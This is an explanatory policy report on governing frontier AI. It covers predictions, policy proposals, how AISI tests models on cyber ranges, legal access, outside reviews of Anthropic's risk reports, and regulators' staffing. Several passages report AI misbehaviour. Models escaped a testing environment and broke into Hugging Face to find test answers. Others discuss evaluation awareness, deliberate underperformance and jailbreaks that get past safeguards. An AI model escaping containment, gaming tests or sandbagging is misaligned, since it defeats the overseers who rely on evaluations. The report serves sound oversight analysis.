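The essay also contains shared predictions, and at least one already looks wrong. Both camps expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but AI solved a major open problem in mathematics in September 2026. The prediction could still hold for experimental science, which, unlike mathematics, needs laboratories.

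They also expected AI to remain mostly a tool, unable to work on its own for long periods, until strong AGI arrived. METR's measurements of long software tasks make this prediction look doubtful but not plainly false, since a system that fails half of those tasks still needs supervision.

Other predictions have done better, partly because they were so cautious. The two camps thought it possible that AI would match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and the 94 per cent score on FrontierMath fits that. Almost no outcome could disprove their statement that none of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029.

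The policy points mostly don't depend on these predictions. If AI surprises even the people who study it, governments have more need of their own experts and of information from companies. The rule against giving AI control of critical systems is based on the danger that current models are unreliable or pursue the wrong goals, and that danger remains. In July 2026, according to a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated testing environment and gained unauthorised internet access.

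Faster progress would also strain the agreement. Narayanan and Kapoor think that outside controls on AI systems can provide much of the safety needed. The *AI 2027* camp agrees for weaker systems but expects such controls to fail as AI becomes superhuman. If strong AGI came soon, that camp would regard the shared programme as far too small. The essay doesn't discuss budgets, so the two camps could support the same testing institute and still disagree about whether it needs 50 people or 5,000.

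### Forty policies and five scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations tested policies against five scenarios, whereas the essay compared the views of rival authors. It began with more than forty possible interventions, many of them from its own scenario work and from a report on Europe and AGI that its researchers wrote with colleagues at RAND Europe and several universities. To qualify, a policy had to be useful in several of the scenarios, concrete enough to carry out, and compatible with the rest of the package.

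Seven staff members then independently scored each policy from one to three for urgency, political tractability (how much support it was likely to get) and difficulty of implementation. They also judged how each policy would perform in each scenario and where it might do harm, said how confident they were in recommending it, and picked their ten favourites. The think tank kept twenty policies that performed well across the scenarios, giving extra weight to those with high confidence ratings and many top-ten votes.

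A policy counted as potentially controversial if at least three of the seven scorers saw serious downsides in particular scenarios or thought its value depended heavily on which scenario occurred. Such a policy could still make the final list, but the published text does not identify which of the twenty were potentially controversial.

The scorecards rate six of the twenty options as very urgent: a unified EU capital market, AI hiring in government, special zones for data centres, AI-powered cyber defence, research on making models harder to misuse, and basic safety science. The report's conclusion also lists six very urgent options, but replaces AI hiring and the research on misuse with simpler digital regulation and a stronger European position in semiconductors.

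The report gives performance in each scenario in words, with no numbers. The table shows its ratings for three of the policies.

| Policy | Plateau | Big AI | Arms Race | Diplomacy | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hire AI expertise | Valuable | Important | Essential | Vital | Essential |
| AI-powered cyber defence | Valuable | Essential | Critical | Important | Critical |
| CERN for AI | Valuable | Important | Critical | Critical | Highly valuable |

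The Centre for Future Generations wants governments to recruit people with recent industry experience, pay them close to industry salaries, and put them in units that can make decisions as well as give advice. It says the Dutch government relied instead on a study it commissioned from an advisory council, which took three and a half years to write a 500-page report on AI. The report came out three weeks before ChatGPT and did not mention large language models. The scorers thought AI hiring would be hard to implement but useful in every scenario, though with less at stake in the Plateau scenario.

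They considered cyber defence easier to implement and more popular politically. The policy would use AI to spot intrusions, fix weaknesses and respond to attacks on government networks and essential services. The think tank says attackers are adopting AI faster, partly because they face no procurement rules or liability.

This proposal partly conflicts with the essay in Asterisk. The think tank wants AI in cyber defence because people react too slowly, while the two camps oppose giving current AI autonomous control of critical systems. A government could let AI detect attacks and require a person to approve any action that might shut down a power station, but waiting for approval would lose some of the speed. The think tank also warns that a badly configured or compromised defence system would be a valuable target. Better cyber security therefore has broader support than the think tank's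 proposal to use AI to provide it.

### American proposals

The main American proposals emphasise national power more. CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) supports the Trump administration's push for innovation and sets out how the federal government could manage serious AI risks without heavy regulation. It recommends making CAISI the government's centre of technical expertise and evaluation, with adequate funding. Officials would also prepare a plan for compulsory testing and information-sharing in case voluntary cooperation with AI companies proved inadequate. Such a plan would take little work to write and would save time in an emergency. The think tank also recommends regular incident exercises with companies and a process for reviewing what went wrong after an incident.

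The America First Policy Institute, a think tank closely aligned with President Trump, also supports CAISI. Its paper *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* urges Congress to give CAISI a legal mandate and more money, and to let agencies hire AI experts outside the normal pay and recruitment rules. The institute wants these experts partly to identify regulations that the government should remove before they hold companies back. The Centre for Future Generations also supports hiring AI experts, but partly to regulate dominant AI companies.

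In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, RAND researchers Mazarr and Agachi (2025) survey existing AI strategies, set out six archetypal strategies for the United States, and identify several no-regret steps as the first foundations of a comprehensive strategy. A government could take these steps before settling on a strategy, so the idea of no-regret extends to uncertainty about what the government will choose to do. A RAND newsletter, *AI could determine national fates and reshuffle the deck of global power*, lists measures that Mazarr thinks would make a country more competitive, including building AI competence in the public sector, teaching AI skills across society and cutting bureaucracy.

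Frelinger and Mueller (2026) make a more military proposal in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, drawing on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The United States would make its AI industry and infrastructure more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying either to win the race to AGI or to slow it down. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course AGI takes and to keep as many choices open as possible. Other proposals also include resilience, but the military part of this one addresses a specifically American concern.

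In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) starts from the premise that AI accidents will become a normal part of life. A country's success will then depend on the benefits of AI minus the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption. Jackson compares four scenarios, in which those costs range from small to far larger than the benefits. In two of them, a country that gets advanced AI late but has 5 per cent lower costs can eventually overtake the country that got it first.

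How soon this happens depends heavily on how large the costs are. Suppose AI brings each country £100 billion a year, accidents and disruption cost the first country £95 billion a year, and the second country starts two years later with costs 5 per cent lower. The first gains £5 billion a year and the second £9.75 billion, so the second's total gains overtake the first's about four years after the first began. If the first country's costs were only £50 billion, catching up would take 42 years. These figures are invented, but they show that the more resilient country catches up quickly only if AI does almost as much harm as good.

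The case for resilience doesn't depend on winning a race. Jackson recommends better cyber security for essential services, investigators who can quickly establish what went wrong, and emergency exercises that include AI failures. Many of these measures would also help with other threats. For example, preparing for an AI-assisted outbreak would improve the response to natural ones. Jackson also wants essential services to be able to run without AI, and accepts that keeping older systems available costs money. That money would be wasted if AI never failed badly, so this is a low-regret investment rather than a no-regret one.

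All four of Jackson's scenarios assume that AI brings large benefits, and none includes human extinction or extreme abundance. This makes them weaker than the five European scenarios for testing whether a measure is worthwhile in every future.

A RAND exercise reported in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) produced similar priorities by a different method. Participants worked through an imaginary crisis called "Robot Insurgency" and afterwards wanted rapid AI and cyber analysis, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan, all in place before the crisis began. Such a scenario makes emergency planning look important almost by design, but it also makes people discover what they would lack, which scoring a list of policies does not.

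### Which capabilities the proposals share

The table compares the four most detailed proposals that cover several of the capabilities. "No" means that a proposal does not recommend the capability, though its authors might still support it.

| Capability | Asterisk | Centre for Future Generations | CNAS | Jackson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts in government | Yes | Yes, at near-industry pay | Yes, at CAISI | No |
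| Independent testing of AI | Yes, by auditors and government | Only as part of other policies | Yes, led by CAISI | As one possible form of assurance |
| Information from AI companies | Yes, compulsory | Through the EU's code of practice | Yes, with a compulsory plan in reserve | Early warnings to emergency managers |
| Skilled sector regulators | No | No | No | No |
| Cyber resilience | As a benefit of using AI | Yes, using AI | Through incident planning | Yes, with non-AI fallbacks |
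| Map of AI dependence | No | For semiconductors | No | Local awareness of AI use |
| Learning from incidents | Yes, through disclosure | No | Yes, through exercises and reviews | Yes, through investigations and exercises |

Expert staff have the broadest support, especially once the America First Policy Institute and Mazarr are included. Most of the proposals would put these experts in a central body such as AISI or CAISI. None of the four is designed to give financial or medical regulators the staff they need to examine AI in their own industries, so anyone who wants to fund those regulators has to make a separate case.

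The same is true of dependency maps. The Centre for Future Generations wants the European Commission to map the semiconductor industry, including the places where the rest of the world depends on European technology, to give Europe bargaining power. That map would not help a benefits office decide what to do if its cloud provider failed.

There is wide agreement that governments need information from AI companies, but less on whether to make companies share it. Both camps in the Asterisk essay would make safety disclosure compulsory. CNAS would prepare a compulsory scheme but use it only if voluntary sharing fell short. A government could safely start by building a secure way to receive and analyse the information, since it would need one under either approach.

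### How much the agreement proves

These proposals are less independent than they look. Several come from RAND, and the European think tank took many of its ideas from a report that RAND Europe helped to write. The proposals also come from AI policy specialists, who recommend that governments hire more AI specialists. The Centre for Future Generations wants governments to recruit generalists with experience in AI governance and foresight, the fields it works in. The advice may well be right, but it would be more convincing if people in other fields, such as hospital managers or tax officials, had reached the same conclusion.

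People with stronger objections are also missing. The essay's two camps disagree about the future of AI, but both already thought governments should pay attention to it. A finance official who believes new agencies usually waste money would have been a harder test.

Another problem with the think tank's scoring is that it used the same five scenarios to find policies and to test them. Policies devised with those futures in mind are likely to do well in them. The think tank's staff also wrote the scenarios, drew up the list and awarded the scores. Outside scorers, or scenarios written by someone trying to make the policies fail, would have been a better test. The think tank does acknowledge that the scores are subjective and only indicative.

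A bigger weakness is that a policy can be useful in every scenario and still not be worth the money. Cost affects the scores only as one part of implementation difficulty, and a high difficulty score didn't rule a policy out. The ratings also run from "useful" to "critical", so they measure how much a policy would help but leave out what the government would give up to pay for it.

The "CERN for AI" illustrates the problem. Modelled on the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, it would be an international institution with enough computing power to train its own models and study how to make AI trustworthy. Its scenario ratings are almost as high as those for cyber defence. The Centre for Future Generations says the project has limited downside if AI progress slows, but also that it must be very large to have any influence. These claims are hard to reconcile. If the institution cost €20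 billion and produced research worth €2 billion in Plateau, it would be useful in that scenario but still lose €18 billion.

The think tank also warns governments against picking individual policies from its list, because many depend on one another. The CERN for AI, for instance, would need the computing power that special data-centre zones are meant to attract. The staff scored each policy separately, and the think tank concedes that its method doesn't capture these connections. A project that works only if several others succeed is therefore a much riskier investment than its score reflects. Hiring experts and improving cyber security are useful even if the rest of the programme never happens.

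Some agreement is also too general to guide spending. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tries to make polarised debates more productive by starting from two conditions for benefiting from AI: people must keep meaningful control over their lives, and relations between rival powers must be stable enough to make that possible. Hardly anyone would object to either condition, but a minister couldn't turn them into a budget without reopening most of the disagreements.

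Other items each reflect one organisation's priorities. A unified capital market and the CERN for AI belong to a programme for European competitiveness. Countering rivals' AI-enabled weapons is part of an American military strategy, and the America First Policy Institute's plan to speed up Pentagon purchases of AI has a similar aim. Some of these may be excellent policies, but their supporters have to justify them separately from the wider agreement on expert staff.

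## What does a government gain by testing AI systems itself?

A government that tests AI models itself can choose the tests, run the same ones on every company's models, and keep staff who understand the results. Testing does not prove that a model is safe, and the British government has no legal right to access the models at all.

### How an evaluation works

An evaluation starts with a question narrow enough to test, such as "Could this model break into a well-secured company network without human help?" rather than "Is this model dangerous?" According to AISI's *Fourth progress report*, the institute ran its early tests in 2024 in four areas: cyber attacks, chemistry and biology, the strength of safeguards, and systems that act on their own.

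The team then needs access to the model. Pre-deployment access is the most useful because the developer can still fix what the testers find before release. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends standard names for levels of access. With black-box access, testers can only send requests and read the replies. With white-box access, they can examine the model's internal workings. Grey-box access falls in between. Deeper access reveals more to testers but also increases what could be stolen.

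Next, specialists design the tasks. For hacking they often build a cyber range, a simulated computer network where a model can attack machines without hurting anyone. They also have to keep the model inside it. The OpenAI models that escaped their testing environment in July were taking a cyber evaluation. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the test's solutions. In another case, a mistake during testing by the security firm Irregular let a Meta model reach the internet and exploit a weakness in an outside service.

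A poor score can mean a weak model or a badly run test, so engineers try to get the model's best performance, a process evaluators call elicitation. They rewrite the instructions, give the model better tools and more time, and run the task again. When testing what the model is able to do, they may also ask the developer to switch off its safeguards, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task.

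Some tasks, such as taking over a target machine, are easy to grade because the model either succeeds or fails. Others, such as giving advice on a biology experiment, need an expert to grade them. Graders also read the record of what the model did, because a model that found the answers online, as OpenAI's models were trying to do, has not shown the skill being tested.

A score means little to a minister without a human comparison. AISI's earlier range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and takes security professionals about 20 hours, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next-best model. Such human comparisons take a lot of scarce expert time. Timing five security professionals on that range would take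 about 100 hours of their work.

Finally, the testers report their findings. Developers need the technical details, ideally before release. Ministers need to know the implications, and the public gets a version that doesn't help attackers. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through its pre-deployment evaluations.

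| Step | Staff | Computing | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the question | Policy officials, threat specialists | Very little | High if it draws on intelligence |
| Get access | Lawyers, security engineers | Usually the developer's servers | High before release, highest for white-box access |
| Design the tasks | Subject experts, often for months | A simulated network for cyber tests | High, because models may train on published tasks |
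| Get the best performance | Machine-learning engineers | The most of any step | High when safeguards are off |
| Grade | Software engineers, subject experts | Modest | High for dangerous outputs |
| Compare with people | Outside professionals | Very little | Participants need vetting |
| Report | Senior scientists, policy officials | Very little | Separate versions for each audience |

Testing AI systems requires secrecy, so a university department could not easily do the whole job. It also requires staff that a ministry can't assemble in the month it first needs a testing team.

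### The Zero Energy test

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes Zero Energy, the hardest cyber range the institute has built. AISI developed its harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC. Another range, The Last Ones, simulates a small, weakly defended company. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately include a way in, so a model has to find weaknesses they did not intend.

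AISI tested three OpenAI models. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 runs. *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of the runs it completed, before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model included as a control, never succeeded. Both successful models did original security research during the runs without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168, and it took five hours, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

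Twelve successes in twelve runs allow AISI to be fairly confident that GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed on this network more than three-quarters of the time. A model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would succeed twelve times in a row only about one time in twenty (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). At the median price, the twelve runs cost roughly $2,000, so most of the cost of such a test comes from building the range and employing the people who run it.

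Three conditions limit what the result says about real attacks:

- AISI had the models' cyber safeguards switched off. An ordinary customer would meet refusals and monitoring. OpenAI's own tests used "jailbreaks", prompts written to get round the safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of these requests, according to OpenAI, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.
- Nobody was defending the network. A real company might notice an intruder and shut it out, though many would not notice within five hours.
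- A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures suggest that the range was still hard, provided that it had the same advantage.

The result still matters because attackers may find ways around those safeguards. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra failed to refuse about one in twelve jailbreak requests. Someone could also steal a model, or wait for a developer with weaker safeguards to match its ability.

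### What ministers learned

OpenAI had already rated both models "Critical" for cyber risk, and AISI's result supports that rating. Before AISI's test, ministers had to rely on the company's own assessment. Companies have reasons to inflate their ratings, to advertise a product's power, or to lower them, to avoid costly restrictions.

AISI could also tell ministers things that no single company's report would contain. It had run Anthropic's model on its easier range in April and OpenAI's on a much harder one by December, so ministers could see how quickly frontier models were improving without reconciling two companies' methods. AISI expects to test other developers' models too. Advice from the NCSC helped make the simulated network relevant to the organisations the agency has to protect.

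Constantin reports that the NCSC responded to the result by urging organisations to reassess their resilience now. Much of its advice would have been sound without the test, which mainly changed how urgent the work looked. A department needs to know how urgent the work is when deciding whether to replace an old system this year or in three years.

### The letter to the Prime Minister

Two days before AISI published the result, its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent Burnham the letter warning that AI might outpace people's ability to control it. According to The Straits Times, the institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations". *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) contains a transcript of the parliamentary hearing on 30 November at which the Prime Minister read out parts of the letter. The directors wrote that AI companies were using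 AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They considered it highly uncertain how far this would go, including whether AI could eventually build better AI without human involvement.

Burnham published the letter that afternoon and proposed four principles for an international discussion:

1. People keep control of AI at every level and can intervene when it goes wrong.
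2. Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts, possibly working inside the AI companies, check whether developers are managing the risks.
4. Governments aim to get the most benefit from AI while reducing the risks.

He plans to pursue them through the G20 group of large economies, which Britain will chair in 2027, and wants an agreement that year.

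It is hard to know how much of this was due to the letter. Burnham had received it only the day before, and said he was also drawing on conversations with other leaders and with AI companies, some of which thought governments needed to intervene. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, pointed out that its report two weeks earlier contained many of the same ideas. The letter probably strengthened a case that others were already making. The principles have no legal force so far.

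The episode does support the argument for building early. Burnham credited Rishi Sunak, who founded the institute as Prime Minister, with creating a "global asset". Nobody knew in 2023 what ministers would be asking in late 2026. If Britain had waited until AI companies were using AI to build AI, it would have had to rely on those companies to explain how serious this was.

### Who can demand access

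AISI cannot make a company hand over a model. Its American and European counterparts have different kinds of backing.

| Body | Legal position | What access depends on |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | No power to compel access | Developers' goodwill |
| CAISI | Works mainly through agreements with developers | Cooperation, with the American government's influence behind it |
| AI Office | Can demand information and access under the EU AI Act | Enforcement, backed by fines |

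The European Union has the strongest formal powers. If the information a company supplies about a general-purpose model isn't enough, the AI Office can require access to the model and evaluate it, using outside experts if it wishes. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, on companies that refuse. But the AI Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, and it does not guarantee the routine early access that AISI gets when developers cooperate.

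The American government can do a lot without a statute because most of the leading developers are American. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes an executive order that reinforces the government's claim to see and assess a model before anyone else.

In September, the Trump administration wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before AISI tested them, "because they're American companies", according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had by then declined twice within a month to submit a model. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped its request, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). A decision in which Britain had no say had put AISI's work at risk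 for several weeks.

Access had been unreliable before. Rowe describes in *MPs on AI* how a parliamentary committee found in 2024 that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, despite an agreement at an international summit in November 2023. By July 2026 access had improved. Narayan told Parliament that leading developers were giving AISI access to recent frontier models before deployment, and that legislation might eventually form part of the government's approach.

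Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants to go further. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of a statutory right to test models and of a power to stop a release. The MPs point out that voluntary cooperation doesn't settle what happens when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants to turn AISI into an independent regulator with powers to enforce safety standards.

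Ministers have so far preferred to keep testing separate from regulation. When asked in October 2025 about giving AISI binding powers, Lloyd replied for the government that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (*AI Security Institute*, 2025). Cavanaugh and Camilleri see an opportunity for AISI to prove its value beyond its relationships with the leading AI companies.

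A legal right of access would help most against a company that prefers not to be tested, since it could lose the British market by refusing. It would help less if the White House asked the company to withhold access. A company caught between the two governments might release its model in Britain late, or not at all, and a British law would be hard to apply to a model that a company uses only inside its American offices. It would also be difficult to compel the help that makes tests informative, such as having engineers explain how the model works. If the tester could also ban the product, companies might share less with it.

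Britain would probably do best to give AISI a right of access that it seldom has to use, and to have a separate body decide what to do about the results. AISI could still get most of its access through goodwill, but it would no longer depend on goodwill alone.

### What tests can miss

Good tests can go out of date within months. In April, the best model finished AISI's easier range in fewer than a third of its attempts. By December, two models had beaten a much harder range in every run they completed. Once every new model passes a test, it can no longer show which model is more capable, so a government has to keep paying for new tests.

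The METR update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that capabilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Longer tasks are part of the difficulty. If a task takes a person a month, measuring human performance on it takes at least a month, and a new model may come out before the comparison is ready.

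Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. A model might follow the rules during an evaluation and break them in real use, or deliberately do badly when tested on a dangerous task. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes, that its models might have stronger hidden abilities than it thinks, and that abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

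These problems make failures much harder to interpret than successes. GPT-6.2 Astra could not have taken over the network twelve times by accident, so the test shows that it has the ability, at least under those conditions. When a model fails, it may lack the ability, it may have held back, or the engineers may not have found the right instructions.

Testers can also miss a danger through bad luck. Suppose a model succeeds at an attack in 10 per cent of attempts. An evaluation that makes twelve attempts would then see no successes about 28 per cent of the time (0.9 to the power of 12). A criminal who made 100 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once, at a total cost of about $17,000 if each attempt cost $168.

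A minister should therefore treat a worrying test result as good evidence and a reassuring one as provisional. Testing can justify imposing restrictions on a model more easily than it can justify lifting them.

### What an outside reviewer can establish

Besides testing the finished model, an outsider can check a company by reviewing its own argument that its models are safe. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did this for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had argued that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing goals their developers did not intend.

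The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right. But they thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and gave less credit to safeguards and training. That reassurance is temporary, because the next model will be more capable. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

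The reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report. It included examples, missing from the public version, that made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than readers of the public version would have supposed. But the reviewers could not check whether the internal version was complete, and Anthropic had the right to veto their review or remove parts of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

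METR had much better access for its next assessment, which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The public can check little of the evidence behind this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. METR was able to publish its main conclusions and say what kinds of evidence were missing. Even with full access, the researchers found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

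Outside reviewers can find weak points in a company's reasoning and say publicly where they disagree. They can't rule out a danger that the company's methods miss, and readers have to trust the reviewers' judgement of whatever the company keeps secret.

### Should governments test models or buy the results?

A government might wonder why it needs its own testers when a private evaluator like METR can get this close to a leading developer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot it ran with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. Such work allows METR to compare practices inside competing companies. Governments could share the cost of it and would not have to fit the specialists into civil service pay scales.

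Private tests can also add detail that a government's own tests lack. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* includes tests on real software and hardware, sorted by difficulty. The table shows the share of challenges each model solved.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Like AISI, Irregular found a sharp improvement, but its results also show where the model still fails. The two sets of results are more useful together, because a minister who saw only the perfect score on Zero Energy might conclude that GPT-6 Astra could break into anything, while one who saw only Irregular's results might think well-secured company networks were still fairly safe.

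Independence is a harder problem. In the newsletter essay *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges contrasts METR's position with banking, where the regulator's supervisors work inside the bank and the bank can't remove them.

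The criticism about authority also applies to AISI, because developers can turn it away just as easily. Public employment does not remove social ties either, because a government that recruits from AI companies will hire people with friends there. But AISI's staff answer to ministers, and an evaluator that hopes for a company's continued business or cooperation has a reason to judge it leniently.

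A stronger reason for a government to have its own testers is that they can work with secret information. When Anthropic removed evidence from METR's assessment, neither ministers nor the public could see it. A government team could read the same evidence, keep it confidential and still tell the Prime Minister what it implied. The team could also design tests using intelligence about hostile states that officials would hesitate to share with a private firm.

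Even a government that buys most of its testing needs a few people who could do the work themselves, because someone has to decide what to ask for, notice when an evaluator hasn't got the best performance out of a model, and explain why two sets of results differ. A small country might employ only those few and rely on partners such as AISI for the largest tests. Britain, which already has a hundred or so specialists, can reasonably run the tests closest to national security itself and buy others for breadth. The British government seems to be taking this approach. According to Westminster Brief, Narayan told MPs in May that the government was building deep capability in AISI and also developing a wider industry to check AI systems.

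If AI progress stalled, there would be few new models to test on a range as difficult as Zero Energy, but the people who built it could still check the AI that public services use. Hiring adaptable staff is therefore a safer investment than building specialised facilities, as long as departments other than AISI can call on them.

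## What do regulators need before they can act on AI?

Even if testing shows that an AI product is dangerous, AISI cannot order a company to change it. Regulators can do so if they have people who understand AI systems, information from the companies that build and use them, legal powers, and a way to share expertise that is too scarce for every regulator to employ.

Britain, the United States and the European Union each lack at least one thing regulators need before they can act on AI. The EU has the strongest powers over AI developers but few people to use them. Britain and the US have respected specialists, but no company has to follow their advice.

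### How a single gap stops a case

Suppose a British bank uses an AI agent, built on a frontier model, to decide who can borrow and at what interest rate. Customers with foreign names complain that the agent rejects them more often than other people on similar incomes. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the bank, opens an investigation.

The FCA first needs someone who can test the agent. A specialist could send it thousands of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's name. If the agent approved 62 per cent of applications with English names and 55 per cent of those with foreign names, the FCA would have strong evidence of discrimination. Without a specialist, it could only ask the bank whether the agent was fair and couldn't check the answer.

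To find the cause, the specialist needs the agent's instructions, a record of its past decisions and the dates when the developer updated the underlying model. The bank may not have those dates. If the developer changed the model without telling its customers, the FCA could prove that the agent discriminates without knowing why.

The FCA can demand documents from the bank, make it pay for an outside review, and fine it. It generally can't do the same to the AI developer, which isn't a financial firm, unless the Treasury has named the developer as critical to the financial system. So the FCA might stop one bank from using the agent while the same fault remains in a model that other businesses use.

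Those businesses might include a recruitment agency and a hospital, whose regulators would face the same problem. Most regulators would fail to find a specialist of their own, but if one team did the technical work for all of them, the second and third investigations would be much quicker.

### How many specialists governments have

Pay and staffing vary a good deal between the three main AI bodies, but none comes close to matching industry pay. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* (autumn 2025) reports that technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars a year.

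| Body | Staff | Technical pay | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | About 250 in August 2025; over 100 technical staff by a later count | £65,000 to £145,000 for most offers | Almost any nationality for technical posts |
| AI Office | 71 in its two enforcement units in summer 2026 | About $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed | EU citizens |
| CAISI | Less than a third of AISI's | About $195,000 at the top of the standard federal scale | US citizens |

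AISI's best-paid technical posts combine a base salary of £68,770 with a "technical talent allowance" of £76,230, which more than doubles what the civil service would otherwise pay. The total, about $196,000, is still roughly a fifth of a million-dollar industry salary and almost the same as the top of the American federal scale. Pay helps to explain why AISI attracts more experienced people than the AI Office, but not why AISI has grown so much larger than CAISI.

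Some of Britain's sector regulators already had many technical staff in 2024. Ofcom, the communications regulator, had about 60 AI specialists among more than 100 technology staff, and the FCA had more than 75 data scientists. But a data scientist who looks for fraud in bank records doesn't necessarily know how to test an AI agent. Ofcom and the FCA are also large and charge fees to wealthy industries, and smaller regulators can't raise as much this way. In February 2024 the government announced a £10 million fund to build AI skills across all regulators, a tenth of what AISI received at its launch.

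### How AISI hired from the leading laboratories

AISI's recruits include Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, told Transformer that the government had freed the institute from much of the usual bureaucracy so that it could work like a start-up.

Civil service jobs in Britain normally go to the best candidate in an open competition, under rules that the independent Civil Service Commission enforces. According to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), AISI approached it in 2024 about the difficulty of hiring people who were among the most sought-after in their fields and had firm expectations about how an employer would recruit them. AISI and the Commission designed a process that followed the rules but let AISI compete for such people, and the Commission has since extended the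 approach to other organisations. A sector regulator could copy it at little cost.

AISI also makes temporary appointments without an open competition. It hired a research engineer and a technical engagement lead this way, each for 24 months (Civil Service Commission, 2025). Short appointments suit people who want to serve briefly and then return to research. But AISI has to replace them every two years, and they take with them much of what they learned about testing models.

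Waiting for security clearance further shortens the useful time of recruits from industry. The Centre for Future Generations estimates that clearance takes six to 18 months for these recruits, who seldom have it already. Someone on a 24-month appointment who waits a year for clearance spends half the appointment without access to the most sensitive material.

Foreign recruits may wait longer for security clearance. According to AISI, the two lower levels of vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. Not every role needs vetting, so AISI can still hire an engineer straight from a laboratory in San Francisco, but that engineer couldn't soon work on tests that use secret intelligence. AISI therefore needs both specialists it can hire quickly from anywhere and specialists who can get clearance.

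### Why the AI Office found it harder

The AI Office can only hire EU citizens and faces informal pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that rigid pay scales make it hard to attract people from industry. Applications took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. At least two staff members left for AISI in 2025.

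The office attracted some excellent people, including the Oxford researcher Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, who came from AISI. Senior posts took longest to fill. Applications to be the office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty the following autumn. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, now has the job.

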